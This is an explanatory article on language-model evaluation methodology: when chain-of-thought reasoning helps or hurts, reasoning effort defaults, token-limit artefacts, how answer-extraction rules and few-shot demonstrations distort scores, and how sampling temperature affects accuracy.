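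In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out which tasks benefit from a chain of thought. They found average improvements of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

Their own experiments on 14 models and 20 datasets showed the same split. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from reasoning first came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

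They also had models first write a plan, as a short program or a set of logical statements. Answering straight after the plan usually gave only part of the benefit. Working through the plan step by step did better, and having a conventional program carry it out did better still. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the steps, which fits the idea that intermediate results act as stored values.

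Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, repeated the comparison with three open models that don't reason at length on their own. The direct condition instructed the models to answer directly and set a tight output limit, 32 tokens on most benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent, with direct answering first.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
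|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The accuracy of direct answers also fell as questions needed more consecutive steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought barely changed. Kurtulush had predicted that reasoning might lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC, but it didn't when answers were extracted correctly. The programming results are harder to interpret because they come from only 164 problems, and the direct condition allowed 256 tokens because a program can't fit in 32. The 7-billion-parameter model also beat a much larger model from the same family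 at answering directly, which suggests that something other than ability affected those scores.

### What counts as a direct answer

The gain from reasoning first depends heavily on the baseline. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, but their baseline was the problem with no instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.9%, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 68 points in Kurtulush's test.

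Both measurements can be right. Given a bare maths problem, a recent instruction-tuned model usually writes out steps anyway, so Pushkin and colleagues measured the effect of asking for steps the model was already writing, while Kurtulush measured the effect of being able to write them. Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes gives an answer first and then tries to justify it, gained 14.1 points from the phrase. If a report gives a small gain from asking for reasoning, the reader can't tell whether reasoning doesn't help or the model was already reasoning without being asked.

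Turning off a model's thinking mode often doesn't stop it from reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with switches for their thinking mode and had a judge look for reasoning in the text before the final answer. With thinking switched off or at its minimum, 99.7% of completions on GSM8K and MATH still contained visible reasoning in the ordinary reply. The figure was 46% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on yes/no questions.

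A strict instruction to answer without any reasoning brought the open-ended figure down to 62%. For four of the models, the researchers also tried a more forceful method, starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box for the model to complete. Mean accuracy for those four was as follows:

| How the evaluator sought a direct answer | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended maths |
|---|---|---|---|
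| Thinking mode off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Thinking mode off, strict instruction | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Thinking mode off, reply begun for the model | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

An evaluator could label any of these rows "no reasoning", though their mathematics scores range from 33% to 84%. Even the bottom row measures direct answering imperfectly, because some models reasoned inside the answer box, and the researchers graded only the first box even if the model corrected itself later.

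A benchmark's answer format can change how much a model reasons with thinking turned off, even when the underlying questions stay the same. Lei and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen3-32B, using multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. In the original format, 87% of completions contained reasoning, compared with 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct.

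A low direct score also doesn't prove that the model needs a long chain of thought. Across 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% when answering directly and 69% with a chain of thought. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal state once, just before it began to write, it reached 85% with a tenth of the tokens. But they worked out a separate adjustment for every question, using states they already knew led to right or wrong answers, so the 85% isn't a fair estimate of the model's unaided ability.

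### When asking for reasoning costs accuracy

The largest reported losses from reasoning first come from a study of everyday generalisations. "Birds fly" is a *generic*, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions. It lets a person reasonably conclude that Tweety the bird flies until they learn that Tweety is a penguin. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on such inferences, using greedy decoding and no demonstrations. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% when answering directly, asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average.

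The researchers read three models' wrong answers. In some, the model treated the generic as a universal rule that a single exception could refute. In others, it required logical proof although the question asked only what was reasonable, or relied too much on how common the trait was. In a few, it reasoned sensibly but stated a conclusion that didn't follow. A model that starts by listing flightless birds can easily fail to conclude that Tweety flies.

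Fourteen of the 18 models got worse and four improved, with changes ranging from −41.5 to +17.4 points. Three older chat models (two versions of Llama 2 and Yi 34B) lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the mean loss is 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two best models, lost only 0.3 points.

Selecting models for their high direct scores also biases the result toward a loss. Such models have little room to improve, and some scored well partly because the direct prompt happened to suit them. The ten models with direct scores below 75% gained 9.2 points on average, mostly because two Code Llama models had started far below chance. Across all 28 models, the mean change was a loss of 3.9 points. Direct answers were also restricted to the single tokens "yes" and "no", whereas a long completion can end without a clear verdict. The results are good evidence that a chain of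 thought can hurt on quick judgements, but the 11-point loss is a poor guide to how much it would hurt a current model, partly because none of the 28 was a reasoning model.

Newer results are similarly mixed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on factual questions. Thinking raised scores for 18 of them. The average change across all 30 was +2.3 points, with a range from −11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thinking made no difference on the most obscure facts, since reasoning can help a model recall a fact but can't supply one it never learned. The losses came largely from models declining to answer more often, so they don't show that those models knew less.

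*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that, with one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking on tasks that involve manipulating the characters in a string. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered.

### Reasoning effort replaces the prompt phrase

With a reasoning model, the evaluator doesn't need a special phrase in the prompt to get a chain of thought, but does need to choose how much reasoning to allow, usually through the reasoning effort setting. If the evaluator leaves it unset, the provider's default applies, which varies between models and even between versions of the same model. The details below come from Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*.

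| Model | Default effort | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Medium | There is a "none" setting |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | No; the lowest level is "low" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | Not reliably; "minimal" may still allow a little |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Not reliably, as with Gemini 3 Flash |

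If someone evaluates Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5 with the same code and no effort setting, the newer model runs at a lower effort level, which may account for part of any change in the score. Setting both to medium doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the top two levels. Google describes its levels as relative allowances with no guaranteed number of tokens. Each provider uses its own scale, so "medium" at one company has no fixed relation to "medium" at another.

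Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request tries to disable thinking. An evaluator can still compare low effort with high effort, but that compares less reasoning with more and includes no condition in which the model answers without reasoning. The result therefore can't be compared with the older studies or with a no-thinking score for Opus 5. Telling the model in the prompt to answer immediately doesn't solve this, because the thinking happens before the visible reply.

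The evaluator may also be unable to check how the model reasoned. By default, Opus 5.5 returns its thinking blocks without their text, so nobody can inspect the reasoning as Lei and colleagues did. The number of output tokens is then the best available evidence of how much the model reasoned.

A separate non-reasoning model can serve as the direct condition, but then the model changes along with the setting. Testing one model in both modes is cleaner because the weights stay constant. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran two Qwen3 models in both modes on HiToM, a set of stories with questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. Thinking lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 58.6% to 68.0%, so the result for one size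 didn't carry over to the other.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models generally do better with more reasoning, but researchers have built tasks on which they do worse, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used questions such as: you have an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious and a navel orange. How many fruits do you have? The answer was always two. The researchers added one to five such distractions, either probability puzzles or snippets of Python code.

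The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they asked each model for a certain amount of reasoning, from none up to several thousand tokens. In the *natural* setup, they let the model decide, drew five completions per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. On the probability puzzles, Claude Opus 4's score fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both setups. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and on the Python snippets its score improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup.

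The controlled results are better evidence that length itself does harm. In the natural setup, all five completions answer the same question, so harder questions can't explain the difference between short and long completions. But a completion may be long because the model has already become confused, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have produced a right answer. This could explain DeepSeek R1's 40-point drop more readily than Claude Opus 4's drop.

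The effect also appeared on some longer tasks. All the models got worse at logic puzzles with many interlocking clues as they reasoned for longer. When predicting students' grades, several shifted from sensible assumptions to plausible but misleading details, though demonstrations largely corrected this. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, stayed high with longer reasoning, so an evaluator who ran only those would miss the problem. A drop on questions designed to distract is also little evidence of how models perform in typical use.

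### Reasoning that runs out of room

A token limit can imitate inverse scaling. Thinking normally counts towards the maximum length of a completion, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer, and most software marks the question wrong. If *c* is the share of completions that run out of room in this way, and *a* is the accuracy of those that finish, then

$$\text{score} = (1 - c) \times a$$

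Suppose that higher effort raises *a* from 80% to 88% but also raises *c* from 2% to 15%. The score falls from 78.4% to 74.8%, even though the model does better whenever it finishes. (Some of the rise in *a* could itself be an artefact, since the hardest questions are the likeliest to run out of room.)

This may have affected the results of Gong and colleagues. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, while on two easier benchmarks effort made little difference. The researchers interpret this as a collapse of slow thinking on complex social questions. But they capped output at 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it, which is little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of those errors could be unfinished answers.

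In a follow-up experiment, they stopped the open models' thinking after a set number of tokens and inserted the marker that ends it, which forced an answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% with a limit of 1,500 tokens, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted thinking and 55.8% with thinking off. Stopping early may have prevented the model from reasoning itself into a mistake, but it also guaranteed an answer to grade, so the experiment doesn't show why the score rose. Rerunning the unrestricted condition with a much higher output limit would separate these explanations.

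The same problem can appear when an evaluator upgrades a model but keeps the old limit. Anthropic advises users of Opus 5.5 to leave room for its extra thinking and to remeasure the effect of each effort level. Before interpreting any drop in score at high effort, an evaluator should count the completions that stopped at the limit and rerun them with a higher one.

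## Worked solutions as demonstrations, and what the grader can read

A model may finish its reasoning and reach the right number but still earn no credit because it writes the number where the extraction rule doesn't look. Demonstrations that contain worked solutions, as in the prompts that Wei and colleagues made popular, show the model both how to reason and how to end a reply. So if the score rises as the evaluator adds demonstrations, the model may be solving more problems, or the software may just be extracting more of its answers.

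### One set of completions, two curves

Pushkin and colleagues separated these explanations on GSM8K by grading the same model outputs in two ways. The dataset's own solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 18". The strict method extracted the answer from the last such pattern and counted the answer as invalid if there was none. The other method prompted the model again to state only its final answer as a single number. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with greedy decoding and no instruction about the answer format. Each few-shot figure is an average over ten random choices of demonstrations.

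| Demonstrations (m) | Invalid under the strict rule | Accuracy, strict rule | Accuracy, further prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 88.6% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The large gain in the strict column came from the model learning to write the hash signs as it saw more examples. The last column shows that it was already solving about 87% of the problems with one demonstration and did slightly worse with 16, so the strict column alone would overstate how much the extra examples helped it solve problems.

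One might object that the further prompt gives the model a second chance to solve the problem. The invalid rates make it possible to check this without using the further prompt at all. If *r* is the share of answers that the strict rule can read and *a* is the accuracy of those answers, the score is *S* = *ra*. With one demonstration, *a* is 3.0 / 3.5, or about 86%. With 16 it is 81.1 / 95.4, or about 85%. The rise in the score then splits into two parts:

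$$S_{16} - S_1 = a_1\,(r_{16} - r_1) + r_{16}\,(a_{16} - a_1)$$

The first term, the effect of readability, is +78.8 points, and the second, the effect of accuracy, is −0.7 points. At m = 1, only about 46 of the 1,319 test questions in each draw have readable answers, and this group may be unusual, but its accuracy is close to the accuracy measured on the whole test with the further prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B had a similar artificial rise under the strict rule, from 10.6% with one demonstration to 78.8% with 16. With the further prompt, those scores were 78.0% and 79.3%. Without demonstrations it scored only 67.3%, so a single worked example raised the score by about 11 points even when format didn't matter, probably by getting the model to reason before it answered. "Let's think step by step", without any examples, produced a slightly higher score of 81.4%.

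### A rule that took the last number

A lenient rule misses fewer answers than a strict one but can pick up the wrong number. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found this problem in OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two open-source frameworks that graded GSM8K by taking the last number in the completion. The paper's prompts asked the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. In one completion the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software extracted 12.

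The demonstrations hid the fault because their solutions ended with "So the answer is" and a boxed number. A model that copied this ending would write no later number that the rule could extract instead. Few-shot prompts therefore consistently beat zero-shot ones under the faulty rule. When the researchers changed the rule to extract the boxed number, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the few-shot scores.

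That first comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot score. They then corrected the few-shot scores too and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Few-shot accuracy was mostly similar to or lower than zero-shot accuracy. The occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, which is two or three questions.

They also blanked out parts of the demonstrations while still using the faulty rule. They first replaced each question with "xxx", then the question and the reasoning, and finally the closing phrase too. The score fell at each stage. It was still above the uncorrected zero-shot level when only "So the answer is" remained, and it returned to that level when everything was blanked out. That phrase contains no information about how to solve a problem, so its benefit must have come from the format.

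In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters worked examples that had been damaged by replacing half the tokens, shuffling the words or blanking out everything. In most cases accuracy barely changed. The researchers conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples. They also cite attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it writes a new one. The models gave the examples little weight.

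Models probably don't ignore the demonstrations entirely. When Cheng and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with no demonstrations and with eight, they found 91 questions that it got wrong both times, 92 that it got wrong only without demonstrations and 91 that it got wrong only with them. The total number of correct answers differed by just one, even though the result changed on 183 questions. The demonstrations clearly affected what the model wrote, but they didn't make it better at arithmetic. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step and box its answer, so the demonstrations had little to add.

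After the correction, Cheng and colleagues still found clear gains from worked examples for Llama-3.2-1B, which is very small, and for two older models, Llama-2-7B and the first Qwen-7B. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any examples, despite being much smaller than the two older models. The benefit apparently depended on whether training had already taught the model to write this kind of solution. The study left out base models, which need demonstrations most, because their output was too erratic.

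### Rankings that depend on the extraction rule

An extraction rule can also change which model scores highest. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, graded five open reasoning models on GSM8K in several ways. Three are shown here. The two with R1 in their names were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| How the software found the answer | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
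|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Flexible pattern | 33.3% | 85.1% | 69.2% |
| Prompt asks for a format, rule looks for it | 93.5% | 85.8% | 54.8% |
| Further prompt beginning "Answer:" | 95.0% | 91.1% | 76.0% |

Under the flexible pattern, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Qwen3 scores 52 points higher than a model four times its size, but under the requested format it scores eight points lower. Requesting a format also helped R1-Llama much less than the other models, so a comparison that relies on an instruction partly measures how well each model follows it.

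The further prompt gave these three models their best scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the researchers also had other models read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and state the answer. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B read its own reasoning, which suggests that this step requires mostly reading and very little problem-solving. The further prompt still produces wrong answers. In a human check of GSM8K cases where it and a rule gave different answers, it was correct in 16.3% and the rule in 6.1%.

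### Do demonstrations hurt reasoning models?

Some researchers argue that worked examples harm models that have learned to reason. Pushkin and colleagues' evidence comes from Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for mathematics. It writes ordinary step-by-step solutions, so it isn't strictly a reasoning model. With the further prompt, it scored 83.8% on GSM8K with no demonstrations and between 72.0% and 73.0% with 1 to 16 examples from the dataset. Only about 0.6% of answers were invalid with this prompt, so format can't explain the drop.

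A model can probably lose accuracy by imitating solutions written in a style that doesn't suit it. The researchers also collected Mathstral's own solutions to the training problems, kept those with correct final answers and used them as demonstrations. Accuracy was then between 81.6% and 83.6%, almost as high as with no demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own solutions (about 89.5%) than with none. Mistral's official score for Mathstral, which used the usual few-shot prompt, was 77.1%, well below the model's score with no demonstrations.

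The best-known warning for true reasoning models comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states, without giving figures, that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says only that worked examples "may hurt". DeepSeek therefore rewrote the few-shot prompts of three benchmarks as zero-shot prompts, but still gave three demonstrations on DROP, a reading comprehension test.

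In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They chose good demonstrations for each test question by retrieving the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy still fell for every model on both benchmarks. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and by 4 to 8 with three.

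The researchers give two explanations, copying from a similar-looking problem and failing to carry over a useful method. Their example of the second is convincing. The test question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has both its neighbours chosen. The demonstration was about forbidden pairs, and the model wrongly ruled out any two adjacent chairs. Their example of copying is less convincing. The model took from the demonstration the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to 18, and applied it to a question about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The researchers treat this as a mistake, but the idea was right even if the model copied it. A number that uses each of those digits once is divisible by 11 only when the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18.

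Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven reasoning models on six maths benchmarks, and five worked examples raised accuracy in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2024, one example worked best for most of the models they tried. It raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs from 10.0% to 56.7%, or from 3 problems solved to 17.

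These gains look different beside DeepSeek's own results for the same models on the same exam:

| Model trained on R1's outputs | Ge and colleagues, m = 0 | Ge and colleagues, m = 1 | DeepSeek's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 72.6% |

Even with the demonstration, every model scored well below DeepSeek's figure. The setup evidently lowered the scores, probably for two reasons. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, while DeepSeek sampled at T = 0.6 and advises against greedy decoding for these models because it makes long reasoning more repetitive. The prompt also contained only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", which may not have triggered the models' usual reasoning.

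The completions fit this account. Without demonstrations, the 32B model averaged 414 reflections such as "Wait" per AIME problem, which looks more like looping than reasoning. With five demonstrations, it averaged fewer than three. On MATH, many completions without demonstrations contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. Demonstrations seem to have corrected both problems. The Llama-based 8B model had by far the best AIME score without demonstrations, 36.7%. Five demonstrations lowered its accuracy on four of the six benchmarks, including AIME, where it fell to 23.3%.

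The results of Wang, Liang and colleagues are a better guide to normal use. Their 7B model scored 51.3% on GPQA Diamond without demonstrations, close to DeepSeek's 49.1%, so its baseline was sound. On present evidence, a reasoning model that is working properly gains nothing from a few worked maths solutions and can score much lower with them. They may help a great deal if the model isn't working properly, but then the evaluator should fix the setup first.

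This evidence is narrow because it comes mostly from mathematics, where training data includes many worked solutions, and most of the models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek's remark, which gives no figures, is the only evidence here about a much larger model. On other tasks, demonstrations can supply something the model lacks, as they did for the unfamiliar notation that Kreikemeyer and colleagues tested. Worked examples also helped some models on the hard logic questions that Qiu and colleagues used, though grading those completions with a second extractor would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

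### Separating ability from format

The easiest check is to report the share of invalid answers next to every score. Pushkin and colleagues' strict curve would not have misled readers who knew that the grader could not read 96.5% of the answers at m = 1. The share should be reported for each value of m, because an average over the whole curve would hide how it changes with m, and for each temperature, because very high temperatures can also make output unreadable.

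A low invalid rate doesn't prove that the software read the answers correctly. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports a rate below 0.1% on GSM8K, using four rules in order: the hash signs, a box, the words "the answer is" and, if none of those is found, the last number standing alone. Almost any completion about arithmetic contains a number, so the fourth rule nearly always finds an answer. The 12 that OpenCompass extracted would count as valid by this measure. The paper also gives the accuracy of the answers found by each rule, which is more informative. If the answers that only the last rule could find are much less accurate than the rest, the software probably misread some of them.

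Even when a grader extracts an answer successfully, it can still go wrong in comparing it with the answer key. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured extraction and comparison failures separately. It found that on questions about a given text, Google's Gemma 3 models followed the required format almost perfectly but still lost marks because their answers were too wordy to match the key.

Grading the same completions with two extractors, one a strict rule and the other a further prompt or a separate model, catches more of these problems. It takes little extra compute because the evaluated model doesn't have to solve anything again. If the two scores differ by the same amount at every m, the choice of extractor shifts the whole curve. If the gap closes as m grows, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B, the model is learning the format from the demonstrations.

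Someone should then read the completions on which the extractors disagree, along with a random sample of the rest. *LogicSkills* (2026) had GPT-4o check 100 answers that another model had extracted. GPT-4o flagged five, and a person reviewed those and ten others. One extraction was clearly wrong, because the model had changed its answer midway and the extractor had kept the old one. Another was ambiguous. The estimate of 98–99% accuracy is a little generous, since no person read the other 85.

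Unreadable answers also need a scoring policy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses by hand and found that its software failed on 1.3%. The paper leaves such responses out of its accuracy figure, but nearly half of the failures were responses with contradictory answers, and others were endless repetition, which most people would call wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B with one demonstration, however, leaving out unreadable answers would raise the score from 3.0% to a much more realistic 86%. When more than a percent or two of answers are invalid, it is best to publish the score both with and without them.

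An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble by stating the required format in an instruction. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's invalid rate at m = 1 from 96.5% to 0.7%. *ABCD* (2026) found that, for most models, about 98% of replies to multiple-choice questions followed the requested format. The instruction should be the same at every m, including zero, so that the demonstrations aren't the only source of information about the format. It must also match the extraction rule, since Cheng and colleagues found mismatches between the prompts and software they examined.

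The format instruction can itself lower a model's score. With one demonstration and grading that used the further prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.9% without the instruction and 83.4% with it. For Mathstral and Llama, the instruction made little difference or helped slightly. An evaluator who wants to measure mathematical ability might therefore let the model answer freely and use the further prompt. If another program has to read the model's replies in actual use, an answer in the wrong format is a failure, and the strict score is the relevant one.

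## How temperature changes an answer

A score can depend on the temperature even when every answer is readable. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often has little effect on a benchmark average, but some models produce nonsense just above 1, and others repeat themselves endlessly when the temperature is too low.

### From token scores to probabilities

The softmax function turns token scores into probabilities. If token *k* has the score *l<sub>k</sub>*, its probability at temperature T is

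$$P(k) = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the top token has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. Other temperatures give the following:

| T | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

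The tokens keep the same order at every temperature, and only the gaps between them change. For two tokens *a* and *b*, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{(l_a - l_b)/T}$$

Halving the temperature T squares the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, and doubling T takes its square root. A token that is 9 times as likely as another at T = 1 is 81 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 3 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the ratio of the more likely token's probability to the other's grows without limit, which is why T = 0 stands for greedy decoding.

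The same temperature can mean different amounts of randomness in different models. If a second model gave the three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities at T = 2 would match the first model's at T = 1. Developers can widen or narrow the gaps between scores during training, so we have no reason to expect T = 1 to suit all models equally.

### How small risks add up

A completion can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any of them might lead it into an error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of doing so, about 37% of 1,000-token answers (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) avoid an error, compared with 82% of 200-token answers. This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that the model never recovers from an error, but it shows why long answers are more sensitive to temperature than short ones.

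The risk per token can also rise steeply with temperature, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in a given place. In an invented example, one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, and 50,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| T | Chance of drawing a senseless token | 1,000-token answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005% | 99.95% |
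| 1 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1.3 | 5.6% | Practically none |

At T = 1.3 each senseless token is still about 800,000 times less likely than the sensible one, but there are 50,000 of them. Real models don't spread probability so evenly across senseless tokens, but the example shows how a model could write normally at one temperature and produce gibberish at a slightly higher one.

### Why an average can stay flat while answers change

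When no such collapse occurs, temperature can change many individual answers without changing the average score much. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a single token chosen from two options. At T = 1, its probability of answering correctly is 0.8 on the first question and 0.3 on the second.

| T | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
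| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average score stays within five points, although the model goes from always solving the first question to solving it two-thirds of the time. Raising the temperature takes probability away from the model's most likely answer. This lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is right and raises it where that answer is wrong, so the changes partly cancel on a benchmark with both kinds of question.

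With longer answers, greedy decoding may not find the model's most likely final answer. Suppose a solution to the duck problem can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 60% and leads to 24 or 26 about equally often, both wrong. The second has a probability of 40% and always leads to 18. The most likely final answer is therefore 18, but greedy decoding always begins the first way and gets the problem wrong.

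### Flat results between 0 and 1

The belief that temperature hardly matters owes a lot to *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten problem sets, asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and found no significant change in average accuracy. Results were similar for eight other models and for four other prompts on a 100-question exam. They recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it made results easier to reproduce with no apparent loss of accuracy.

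Two of the ten problem sets, one of law school logic problems and one of SAT maths questions, did show significant differences. Renze and Guven traced these differences to individual problems. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a problem right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, while at higher temperatures its results were mixed. The average over all problems stayed similar, as in the two-question example.

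Their statistical test was not very sensitive, however. It treated the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, although the questions were the same, so differences in difficulty between questions could hide a small effect of temperature. Seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, which would be very unlikely if the test suited the data. The results are good evidence against a large effect on those exams, but they can't rule out a loss of a few points.

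In a more recent study, *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same questions at both temperatures. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model achieves complete recall if it gives every documented answer and no wrong one, and partial recall if it gives only some of them.

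In a test of four open-weight models, raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 with everything else fixed changed complete recall by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions. None of these changes was significant, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Partial recall changed a little more, by up to 1.55 points, or 17 questions.

Part of this stability may come from other settings. For three of the four models, the study's standard settings also discard unlikely tokens, which would prevent the worst effects of sampling at T = 1. But the settings for the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, discard none, and its complete recall still changed by only 0.18 points. The final answers were also at most three sentences long, and a model has fewer chances to go wrong when recalling a date than when writing a program.

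### Greedy decoding against sampling

Results differ on longer and more exacting tasks. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1, without a truncation sampler, on seven models from 2024 or earlier. They drew between 16 and 128 completions per question and averaged the scores. The table shows three of the models, with the greedy score first.

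| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 89.6 → 84.1 | 58.5 → 31.8 | 67.7 → 48.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 84.5 → 83.8 | 67.6 → 64.4 | 83.5 → 72.0 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 89.2 → 88.8 | 74.6 → 72.5 | 76.2 → 76.2 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 → 75.2 | 23.5 → 18.4 | 23.7 → 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 → 50.1 | 26.8 → 29.2 | 18.2 → 19.1 |

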